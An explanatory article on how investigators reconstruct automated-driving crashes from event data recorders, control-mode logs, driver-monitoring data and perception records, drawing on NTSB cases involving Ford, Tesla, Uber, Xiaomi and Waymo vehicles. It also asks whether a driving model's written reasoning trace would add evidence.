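# What crash investigators needed from automated driving logs, and whether recorded model reasoning would help

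## What a crash investigation asks and what an automated car records

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, was steering the Ford and holding its speed at about 75 mph. One module in the car should have recorded what the camera and radar detected just before impact, but it held no record of the crash, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

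Investigators of automated-car crashes still work from tire marks, damage and witness accounts. They also use driving logs, meaning any data about the trip that the vehicle or its maker stored, in the car or on company servers. Some newer driving models also write out a reason before they act. Whether that text would help an investigator depends on what the existing records leave out.

### Who investigates, and to what end

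Several bodies may examine the same crash, and they want different things from it.

The NTSB is an independent federal agency. It chooses which highway crashes to investigate, and one reason to choose a crash is that it involves emerging technology, according to Poland and Bruce's *NTSB Investigative Process for Crashes Involving Highly Automated Systems*. A team leaves for the scene within hours and usually stays about a week. Specialists then work through tests, medical records and recorded data, and write up the facts before analyzing them. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* says the agency aims to finish within 12 to 24 months, though the San Antonio investigation took 25.

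An NTSB investigation produces a statement of probable cause, the formal finding on why the crash happened, and safety recommendations that the agency cannot enforce. The NTSB assigns no fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. In the San Antonio crash, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond to the stopped Honda, due to distraction that resulted from overreliance on the automation. It listed the Ford system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. Because a single finding can cover both the driver and the automation, investigators need evidence about both.

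The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, sets vehicle safety standards and can require a maker to recall vehicles that have a safety defect, although makers start many recalls themselves. Since 2016, NHTSA has considered a vulnerability in automated safety technology to be a defect if it poses an unreasonable risk. An agency looking for defects cares less about a single crash than about whether the same software would fail the same way in every other car that runs it.

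Police usually arrive first and ask whether anyone broke the law. The NTSB does not investigate crimes, so if a crash turns out to be a criminal act, local police or the FBI take the lead. In San Antonio, the police also removed the Ford's airbag module and retrieved its data, and their body cameras recorded the driver's first account. Courts decide who is liable. Private lawyers cannot take part in an NTSB investigation, but they can obtain its factual material later, as the Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* describes for aviation cases.

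The NTSB designates organizations with useful expertise, which can include the vehicle's manufacturer, as parties to an investigation. In San Antonio, the parties included the city's police department and Ford. Under the rules in the NTSB's *The Party System*, a party sends technical people, never lawyers, and checks the factual reports for accuracy. It stays out of the analysis, though it may submit its own proposed findings. The agency has about 400 employees to cover every mode of transport and could hardly manage without this help. But the company whose product is in question may be the only one able to read the evidence. Ford retrieved and decrypted the San Antonio driver-monitoring data with a tool that is not on the market.

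### Levels of automation

How much there is to ask about the software depends on how much of the driving it was doing. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from level 0 to level 5. The NTSB, in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, groups the levels into three bands:

- **Levels 0 and 1.** The car gives warnings, brakes in an emergency, or helps with either steering or speed.
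- **Level 2, partial automation.** The system steers and controls speed together, while a human driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. BlueCruise belongs here, even when it lets the driver's hands leave the wheel.
- **Levels 3 to 5.** An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task under set conditions, with no human watching the road. Companies testing an ADS often keep a safety driver on board who does watch.

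A level 2 driver has to monitor the automation, and the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that decades of research show people do this poorly. When a level 2 car runs into something in plain view, the software and the driver have usually both failed, and an investigator has to explain both failures.

### Five questions and the records that could answer them

Most of what an investigator wants to learn from an automated car falls under five questions. The right-hand column shows the evidence the NTSB had in San Antonio.

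| Question | Record that could answer it | Available in San Antonio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did the vehicle move? | Event data recorder (EDR) | Five seconds of speed, pedal and steering data; 74.7 mph at impact, no braking |
| Who was in control? | A log of control status: whether the human, the automation or both were steering, braking and accelerating. Some rules require a dedicated recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) | Mode changes in data the car had sent to Ford; a monitoring module that records only while BlueCruise is on; the driver's own statement |
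| What did the software perceive? | Perception record: the objects it detected, what it took them for, and how confident it was; camera images of the road | No object data and no road images |
| Why did it choose its action? | Logs from the planning software; a replay of that software on the recorded inputs; possibly a written reason | No record; Ford's description of how it had designed the system |
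| What were the people doing? | Driver monitoring system (DMS), phone records, interviews; for driverless cars, logs of remote assistance staff | Gaze data for five seconds, one photograph, records for one of the driver's two phones |

The EDR is the most standardized of these. It is usually in the airbag control module, which continuously measures things such as speed, braking and throttle and holds the last few seconds of readings in temporary memory. If acceleration changes sharply enough or an airbag deploys, the module writes those readings to permanent memory. Writing takes time and electricity, so the module needs reserve power in case the crash cuts its supply.

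NHTSA's original rule, from 2006, called for five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings per second. The agency later found that five seconds often missed the critical maneuver in intersection and road-departure crashes, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases in 20 seconds at ten readings per second from September 2028. The sampling rate matters on a highway, where a car at 74.7 mph covers about 55 feet between readings at the old rate and about 11 feet at the new one.

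EDRs can also fail to record a crash for mundane reasons. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia, and two people died. The recorder in one of the stopped cars, a Toyota Prius, held data on three other events but not on this crash, and the NTSB concluded that the ignition had probably been off. The recorder in the other, a Hyundai Elantra, captured five seconds at 0 mph with the engine idling, which showed that the car had been stationary.

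Even a perfect EDR would not answer the fourth question, why the software did what it did. The San Antonio data show that the Ford held its speed and never requested emergency braking. The NTSB read this as a sign that the system had detected no forward hazard, but several causes could have produced the same data. The sensors may never have picked up the Honda, or they may have picked it up and the software may have had too little confidence in the detection. Ford had also designed the cruise control not to slow for detected stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because it worried about false alarms and sudden needless braking. The investigators learned of the 65 mph rule from Ford's account of its design, not from a log.

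### The data in one imagined crash

Suppose a driverless car is driving down a city street at 35 mph at dusk when a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van. The car brakes half a second before it hits the bicycle.

An automated car's data start with its cameras, radar and often lidar (a laser scanner). These sensors produce so much raw data that a car may keep only a sample. The Ford in Philadelphia saved six road images, one per second, at 120 by 160 pixels.

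Perception software then turns the streams into a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and confidence level. If the car stores this list, it is the perception record. The Mach-E's software tracked several objects, but its module kept data only on the lead vehicle, the one ahead in the same lane. If the imagined car also stored data only on the lead vehicle, a cyclist approaching from the side might never appear in the log.

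Next, planning software predicts where each object will go and picks a path and a speed. The car's records may hold less about this step. None of the Mach-E's recorders stored the speed limit the car had detected, or whether the cruise function that follows the limit was on, though both could help explain the car's speed.

The plan becomes a command that the brakes and steering must carry out. A log of the command does not show whether they did. In the last fifth of a second before the Philadelphia impact, the module recorded a request for a collision warning. It did not record whether the car issued the warning, so the NTSB could not determine whether the driver received it. In the imagined crash, the EDR would record the last step, when the brakes act and the speed drops.

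Several causes could explain that half second of braking. Low sun may have blinded the camera. The perception software may have classified the cyclist as part of the van, or it may have recognized a bicycle but the planner predicted that it would wait. Or the planner may have commanded braking in time and the brakes responded late. The speed curve could look the same in all of these cases, but each needs a different repair. Some newer systems make the cause even harder to find because they run most of these steps through one neural network, which may not produce a list of objects to record.

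### Measurement, interpretation and stated reason

A driving log contains different kinds of evidence. Recorded speed is a measurement that can be wrong, but an investigator can check it against physical traces such as tire marks and crush damage.

"This object is a bicycle" is an interpretation that software drew from measurements. The Philadelphia log has measurements and interpretations in the same row. Two seconds before impact, the module recorded the Ford's own speed as 71.1 mph and a lead vehicle 233 feet ahead as "Moving", with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. The stopped Elantra was only about 209 feet ahead at that moment and in a different position across the road. By comparing the positions, the NTSB worked out that the entry was probably a third car, a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped ones. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the system detected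 no vehicle, but every row still contains "Moving" because that is the default value, which a reader could mistake for a detection.

A recorded interpretation can be false and still be good evidence. In San Antonio, the DMS, a camera that judges whether the driver is attentive, rated the driver as attentive through the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence. He looked at the road for about one of those seconds. The rating was badly wrong about the driver, but investigators need it because it shows what the software had concluded and so explains why the car gave him no alert in that time.

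A reasoning trace is text that a driving model generates before its path, stating what it sees and why it will act, such as "I slow because of the bicycle." The Fords' records contained nothing like this. The EDR can confirm that the car is slowing, and an investigator can compare the model's interpretation that there is a bicycle with the camera images. The trace adds the claim that the bicycle is the reason the car is slowing.

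Investigators have long experience checking people's statements. The Philadelphia driver put her speed at no more than 64 mph, but the airbag module recorded 72.4. The San Antonio driver told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road", and the NTSB could compare that statement with gaze data. A log could settle both claims because they were about things a sensor had measured or tracked. "Because of the bicycle" is a claim about what the car would have done on the same street without the bicycle, and no recorder contains that information. To find out, someone would have to rerun the software on the same images with the bicycle removed.

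## Who was in control, and what the people were doing

Before asking why driving software did something, an investigator has to establish that the software did it, not the driver. A log of control status would settle this if it had separate entries for steering, braking and accelerating, since the driver may be doing one while the software does another. The entries would also need precise times because control can change in less than a second.

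Asking whether the automation was on does not establish who was in control, because these cars have no single switch for it. In the 2015 Tesla Model S, the cruise function held the speed and the distance to the car ahead. A second function, Autosteer, kept the car in its lane but worked only once the cruise function was on. Tesla called the package Autopilot. A driver who used only the cruise function was steering while software managed the speed, so both "on" and "off" would be partly wrong.

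Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a mode that requires hands on the wheel. According to the NTSB, if a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches to the hands-required mode. The driver can also turn the wheel without ending hands-free mode, as long as the car stays in its lane, so the driver and the system can both be steering in that mode. Control can also overlap when automatic emergency braking acts while a human is driving. A Ford driver can turn that braking off and still use BlueCruise.

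So an investigator can learn from the mode which functions were ready to act, but not who acted, and may not be able to tell who changed the mode. The Ford in San Antonio switched modes several times on its last trip. One set of data that it sent to Ford covers the trip up to 6 seconds before the crash, but does not show whether the driver or the system made each change. A switch to manual could mean that an alert driver took over, or that the software disengaged and left a distracted driver in control.

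In San Antonio, investigators had to work out from partial records that BlueCruise was on, because Ford's continuous record of the driving mode stopped five and a half minutes before the crash. The driver-monitoring module had stored the last five seconds, and it records only while BlueCruise is on, so the existence of that recording was evidence that the system was active.

### Williston: a long log with no view of the driver

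On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran under the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. The car had no event data recorder, which the rules did not require, but it had a memory card that typically keeps everything the car has stored since it was new. For the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla supplied 53 variables covering the 42 hours before the crash, along with text on 42 kinds of error message.

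This made it fairly clear who or what was in control. Autopilot had been active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. The driver's last input came 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he raised the cruise speed to 74 mph. After that, the log records no braking, no substantial change in steering angle and no other use of the Autopilot controls. A standard EDR would have helped much less. The NTSB wrote that the data in NHTSA's rule were not enough to answer "even the simplest questions of who/what controlled an automated vehicle".

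The car sampled some variables at a fixed rate and logged others only when they changed, so part of the evidence that the driver did nothing is an absence of entries. That absence is good evidence only if the recorder was working, and the fault codes it stored at the moment of impact suggest that it was.

From 9.7 seconds before the collision, the demand for motor torque fell steadily. The NTSB attributed the fall to a downhill grade, and the road there descends at about 2 percent. Anyone who looked at torque demand alone could have mistaken the fall for the driver or the cruise control easing off.

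The log also had large gaps. The camera images on the card came from an earlier, unrelated event and had no timestamps. Tesla could not supply the car's route, so investigators worked it out from the starting point, the few roads available, the speeds and the turns. The route mattered because Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps. Neither of the main roads on this trip had limited access. The log did not show whether the software had identified the truck or where the driver was looking.

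Autopilot treated small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was engaged, and these were the closest thing to a record of his attention. In 37 minutes it detected them seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, and one gap lasted nearly six minutes. The car also displayed a "Hold Steering Wheel" warning seven times. Six of those warnings progressed to a chime, but none reached the second, louder chime. The matching counts suggest that the driver touched the wheel for a few seconds when the car prompted him and then let go.

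Above 45 mph, the first warning came only after the driver's hands had been off the wheel for one to five minutes, depending on conditions. A driver who touched the wheel only when prompted would therefore leave evidence of his presence every few minutes at best. After the crash, Tesla shortened the wait at those speeds to two minutes, or three with a vehicle ahead, and locked drivers who had received three sets of warnings out of Autosteer for an hour or until a restart.

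Wheel torque is weak evidence of attention because driving is mostly a visual task. As the NTSB pointed out, a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. A driver with folded arms may also be watching closely. The NTSB therefore used the profile of the road to calculate that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered in that time. The NTSB concluded that he was inattentive but could not determine why. His phone and one of his laptops were too damaged for a conclusive examination.

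NHTSA also drew on the Tesla's data and agreed on the basic facts. The car was in Autopilot mode at the time of the collision, and the emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake. NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect, because it found no case in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it had let the Tesla driver disengage for so long. The two agencies did not disagree about who was in control, but no log could settle the open question of whether a system that works as designed can still be badly designed.

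### Mountain View: who turned the wheel

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X in Mountain View, California, left its lane on US 101 and entered the gore, the paved wedge between a highway and a diverging ramp. It hit a damaged crash cushion in front of a concrete divider, and the driver, Walter Huang, died. The NTSB established from the car's data that he was using cruise control and Autosteer. KQED, citing the agency's preliminary findings, reported that Autopilot had been on for the 18 minutes and 55 seconds before the crash.

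The mode was therefore clear, but it was less obvious who had steered. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View* (2018) gives the preliminary timeline. Eight seconds before impact, the Tesla was following another vehicle at about 65 mph. Seven seconds before impact it began to steer left, and by four seconds before impact it was no longer following a vehicle. Over the last three seconds its speed rose from 62 to 70.8 mph, with no braking or evasive steering.

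The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds, but the turn began a second before those six seconds, so the hands data can't show whether the driver or the software started it. The NTSB did attribute the movement to Autopilot. Its probable cause first cites the system steering the car into the gore because of its limitations, then the driver's lack of response. A log that recorded the driver's force on the wheel separately from the steering motor's would have shown directly which of them started the turn.

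The acceleration is easier to explain, because Tesla's cruise control speeds up to the driver's chosen speed once the way ahead is clear, and the car's speed began to rise about a second after it stopped following another vehicle. A graph of speed alone would not show whether the cruise control or the driver pressing the accelerator caused the rise.

Tesla's public statement, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020), stressed the six seconds in which the car detected no hands on the wheel and the roughly five seconds in which Huang had a clear view of the divider. The six seconds match the preliminary findings. But the car had detected his hands for 34 of the last 60 seconds, which makes him seem more engaged in driving than Tesla's statement does.

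By that measure, Huang was far more engaged than the driver in Williston, whose hands registered on the wheel for about 1 percent of his time on Autopilot. Yet the NTSB found that Huang was likely distracted by a game on his phone, which a steering-wheel torque sensor could not have detected.

### Automation that switches off just before impact

In both Tesla crashes, Autopilot was on until impact. In other crashes, the system switched off just before impact, either because the driver braked or swerved at the last moment or because the software gave up control by itself. In 2022, NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. It found that Autopilot had aborted control less than one second before the first impact, on average. Investigators who knew only the mode at impact could mistake crashes like these for manual driving.

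NHTSA's crash-reporting order, in force since 2021, requires a company to report a qualifying crash if a level 2 system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. This window keeps last-second handovers in the data, but it also includes crashes in which the driver switched the system off 25 seconds before impact and had plenty of time to look around. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the sequence of events.

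On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 on an expressway in Anhui province, China, hit a concrete barrier near roadworks and caught fire, and three university students died. The car had been using NOA, Xiaomi's highway assistance system. *小米SU7事故后* (2025), an article in 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily), sets out the timeline that Xiaomi published. The car identified an obstacle about 2 seconds before impact. One second later, the driver took over, and the recorded state changed from assisted to human driving.

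The warning came about 64 meters from the obstacle, and NOA began to slow the car from 116 km/h, according to *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), another Chinese newspaper article. Automatic emergency braking never triggered. Xiaomi said it did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. Carscoops reported that after taking over, the driver turned the wheel 22 degrees to the left and braked at 31 percent, then at 38 percent a second later. The car was traveling at 97 km/h just before it hit the barrier.

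By the definition of control status, the human was in control at impact. That entry would be correct but a poor guide to the cause, because the automation had driven the car to within 64 meters of the barrier. A simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB discusses in its report on the Ford crashes, gives an idea of how much a driver can do in 2 seconds. Drivers who had just looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, compared with 1.5 seconds for those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds. They were driving manually, so the figures apply only loosely to someone supervising automation. Even so, a driver who braked and steered within about a second of the warning reacted quickly.

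Xiaomi's timeline is also coarse for events this fast. Its entries are a second apart, and it places the impact between one and three seconds after the takeover. The distance suggests a time near the short end of that range. At speeds between 116 and 97 km/h, a car covers 64 meters in 2.0 to 2.4 seconds, which leaves a little over a second of human control. The two speeds also do not show how much of the slowing came from NOA and how much from the driver.

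All these figures come from the car's maker. Fortune (2025) reported that police were investigating, and that Xiaomi's initial account also mentioned earlier alerts because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel. Shen reported in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* that authorities in the city of Tongling set up a special team for the case. Such a team would need the underlying log, with finer timing than the published version and separate entries for braking by the car and braking by the driver.

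### What the driver was looking at

Once investigators have shown that a level 2 system was in control, they need to know whether the driver was watching the road. The Fords recorded better evidence of this than the Teslas did. A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's gaze, and a module stored the result five times a second for the last five seconds.

In San Antonio, the driver spent four of those seconds looking at the infotainment screen. The table is based on the NTSB's list of his glances. The last column applies Ford's rule for distraction alerts, under which the system counts how long a driver has continuously looked away and gives an alert at 5 seconds.

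| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Count at the end of the glance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Infotainment screen | At least 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Infotainment screen | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Infotainment screen | 1.0 second |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 |

The glances at the road totaled 1 second, according to the NTSB's analysis. One passage of the agency's report gives the total as no more than 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of the longest single glance.

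The count went back to zero whenever the camera detected a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds, which is a single reading at five readings a second. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole trip without an alert, while watching the road for 4 percent of the time. The NTSB found that such glances were too short for the driver to recognize the stopped Honda as a hazard but long enough for the module to class him as attentive. That label probably meant little more than that the count had not reached its limit, which makes the medium to high confidence attached to it less puzzling.

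Five seconds of gaze data also made the driver seem more attentive than he was. None of his recorded glances at the screen reached 2 seconds, the longest that NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for the design of in-car devices. The data the car had sent to Ford went back further and contained two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each alert meant that he had looked away for at least 5 seconds, and possibly 8, because a driver who is looking at the instrument panel gets a purely visual alert first, and these data did not show which sequence had occurred. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

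His account was partly right. He told the police that BlueCruise was on and that he was following directions to a charging station, and the recorded data fit both statements. He said of the crash, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all", which would fit a last look at the road 0.2 seconds before impact. Two weeks later he insisted to Ford that he had been paying attention, but acknowledged he might have glanced at the screen. He may have believed he was paying attention, since he did keep looking up. The NTSB could not ask him about it because he declined an interview through his attorney.

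The camera also stored one photograph, taken 2 seconds before impact, in which the driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. According to the gaze data, he was looking at the infotainment screen at that moment. Without those data, the photograph might suggest that he was falling asleep, because lowered eyes could look much the same.

In the Philadelphia crash, the photograph was better evidence than the gaze data. The gaze data showed the driver looking at the windshield for all of the last five seconds, yet she did not respond to the stopped cars ahead. The photograph shows her holding a rectangular object that resembles a phone, and the NTSB determined from the surroundings that it was at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators then put a test driver in another Mach-E, matched her position and had him look at a phone held in the same place. The system classed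 his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time. The camera points at the driver's face from behind the wheel, so it cannot capture an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

"Front Windshield" is the software's interpretation of the angle of the driver's eyes and head, not a measurement. The angle may have been right, but the software could not tell whether something was blocking the view.

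The test showed that she could have used her phone without getting an alert, but not that she did. Phone records ruled out a call or text message at the time of the crash, and investigators did not have the phone to check for use of other apps. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit, so alcohol could also explain why she faced forward and did not react. The agency named both alcohol and likely phone use in its probable cause finding.

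### Safety operators and remote staff

The safety driver in an automated test car has much the same job as a level 2 driver. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The safety driver told the NTSB that she had been monitoring the system's display. Video from a camera inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down, then up at the road about a second before impact. The NTSB found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and named her failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause.

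The video was more useful than the Fords' gaze data because it covered far more than five seconds and investigators could judge for themselves where the operator was looking, without relying on a software label. According to the car's log, she took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the automation off. A report that gave only the mode at impact would therefore show that a human was driving.

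A person may still influence what a car does when nobody is on board. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, drawn partly from video, of an empty Waymo car that approached a school bus in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The bus was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

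The stopped Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who answer driverless vehicles' questions or give them guidance from a distance. A fourth car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. No crash occurred.

A record of control status would accurately show the automation steering, braking and accelerating throughout, but it would leave out the remote assistance agent in Michigan. Remote assistance staff give information or advice and do not operate the controls, so their part appears only in the record of the exchange.

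The text of the exchange does not show whether the agent had a clear view of the stop arms and made a mistake, or was looking at a poor or outdated image. A mistake despite a clear view would be a matter of training or workload, while an image problem would be a matter of cameras and data links. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the images the agent saw and their arrival times.

The software's decision to proceed also needs explaining, because the car had already stopped for the bus, and the lights and stop arms were still in view when it left. The software may have treated the agent's reply as final, or it may have weighed the reply against its own detections and still proceeded. If replies are final, a single wrong one can override what the sensors detect.

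A month before the incident, Waymo had notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles, after reports that its cars were passing stopped school buses. Someone who saw only the car's movements on January 12 might conclude that the update had failed. The exchange with the agent suggests another possible cause, and the NTSB did not say which was responsible in its account of March 3, 2026.

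## What the software perceived and decided

An automated car can hit an object that it never detected. It can also detect an object and still hit it, because the software predicts the wrong path for the object, assigns the detection too little confidence, or follows a rule against responding. To tell these failures apart, investigators need records of what the software perceived, planned, and commanded, and an account of the rules its designers gave it.

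### Tempe: early detection, wrong prediction

Uber supplied all of this for the Tempe crash of March 2018. The NTSB received data covering the car's 39 minutes on public roads, including the software's classifications, predicted paths, and planned and executed actions. Uber also played back the sensor data for the investigators, who built a timeline from it. They found the recorded movements consistent with data from the Volvo's own modules. The software had reported no sensor or system failure, so a broken part did not explain the crash.

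The car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined their data to detect objects and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class and the object's tracking history (the places where the sensors had already located it). For example, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software would change its plan or brake.

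The software assigned no goal to an object it classed as "other". It treated the object as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classing them as pedestrians.

The woman was pushing her bicycle across the road from the median, on the car's left. The car was in the right-hand lane and had just sped up to about 44 mph because the speed limit had risen. The log then shows the following.

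| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Static after each switch; along the left lane when the class holds |
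| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The car detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away. But whenever the software changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. A single position gives neither a speed nor a direction, so after each change the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the classification lasted until another reading, the software applied the goal for that class, which for a vehicle or a bicycle was to travel along the lane with the traffic. Her recorded positions, plotted together, show that she was walking across the road.

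The wrong predictions also led to a bad plan. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified her as a static object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her on the right. That would have been reasonable for a static object, but she was walking from left to right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the maneuver was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

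Radar detected the woman about 5.6 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible in the forward camera footage only about 2 seconds before impact. Without this log, someone might have concluded from the footage that no system could have detected her much earlier. Police later tested the view at the site under the same lighting. An officer driving the SUV could see a colleague in similar dark clothing, standing near the median with a bicycle, when the SUV was 637 feet from the point of impact.

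The car slowed from 44.6 to 43.2 mph between 2.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact because it was going to turn right at the next intersection. The software had generated that plan 3.6 seconds before impact. The car's speed is misleading too, because the drop looks like a response to the woman.

### The built-in delay before braking

Uber limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 meters per second squared, or about 0.71 g, and limited changes in deceleration to 5 meters per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision would require exceeding these limits, the software classed the situation as an emergency and delayed braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression".

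During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over, but the software did not alert her when the second began. Uber said it added the delay because a false alarm could cause an extreme and unnecessary maneuver.

If the danger remained after the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the software would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

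In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended with the alert at 0.2 seconds. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The delay on its own may not have made the largest difference. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the software had started braking at 1.2 seconds and kept to its limits, the car would still have hit her at 31 to 35 mph. Under those limits, the car needed about 140 feet to stop from 45 mph, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before it would otherwise have hit her. At 3.9 seconds it was 243 feet away and had plenty of room to stop, but the software was predicting that she would travel up the next lane.

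The braking limits also mattered a great deal. Police estimated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted emergency braking with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so a real car might have done worse.

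The car lacked this protection because its factory collision-avoidance systems switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brake module also could not prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

### What the Tempe log could and could not explain

The NTSB worked out the software's part in the crash from the log and the software's design, without any written reasoning from the software. Investigators could see in the log when the woman's class changed and what path the software predicted each time. To understand why the software kept returning to treating a person walking steadily across a road as a static object, they also needed to know that it discarded an object's tracking history whenever it assigned a new class. Similarly, someone who did not know that Uber had deliberately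 programmed a one-second delay before braking could mistake it for a slow computer or a failed brake.

The record explains less about why the software never classed the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. But the software could class such a person as a pedestrian; it just would not give them a goal. The rules therefore explain the poor predictions better than the wrong classes. The timeline lists the classes the software settled on, but not which features of the sensor data led to them.

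Despite this gap, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, so that a wrong class would do less harm. It also allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block, removed the one-second delay and let braking build up four times as fast. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This supports the NTSB's account, although Uber ran the test itself. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the result does not show how much each change contributed.

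The probable cause does not mention any of these software errors specifically. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, presented the finding to the US Senate in his testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019). It cites the safety driver's inattention and lists Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor. Sumwalt also said that turning off Volvo's warning and braking systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. The detailed log helped investigators trace the crash to decisions by Uber's engineers, which the formal finding treats as a failure of the company's safety management.

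### San Antonio: an empty module

The San Antonio investigators had no such timeline, because the Ford's BlueCruise module contained no data from the crash. It should have stored detections and confidence levels, along with camera images from 2 seconds before the crash to 3 seconds after. Ford suggested to the NTSB that a sudden loss of power might have kept the module from saving its data, but the agency did not establish why the data was missing.

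Other modules showed that emergency braking was enabled, so it did not fail to act because the driver had turned it off. But this does not show whether the sensors had detected the Honda.

Investigators also had to use a witness's memory to work out whether the Ford had been close behind a Chevrolet that swerved around the stopped Honda just before the crash. If it had, the Chevrolet would have hidden the Honda until the last moment, leaving the software very little time to detect it. An object list might have settled the question, but none of the Ford's systems had recorded the Chevrolet. The Chevrolet's driver thought that 5 to 15 seconds had passed between her lane change and the collision she saw in her mirror. The NTSB concluded from this estimate, the length of straight road and the Ford driver's account that the Ford had not been directly behind her.

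### The 65 mph rule

Even if the sensors had clearly detected the Honda, the cruise control would not have slowed down, because Ford's rule is that it does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Ford defines a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors have never interpreted as moving, so the rule does not seem to cover a car that the sensors had tracked as it braked to a stop.

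Ford worries most about false alarms at high speed, when the software has to pick targets at long range and is more likely to mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car. Below 65 mph, the cruise control can respond to stationary vehicles, but only if the sensors classify them as hazards.

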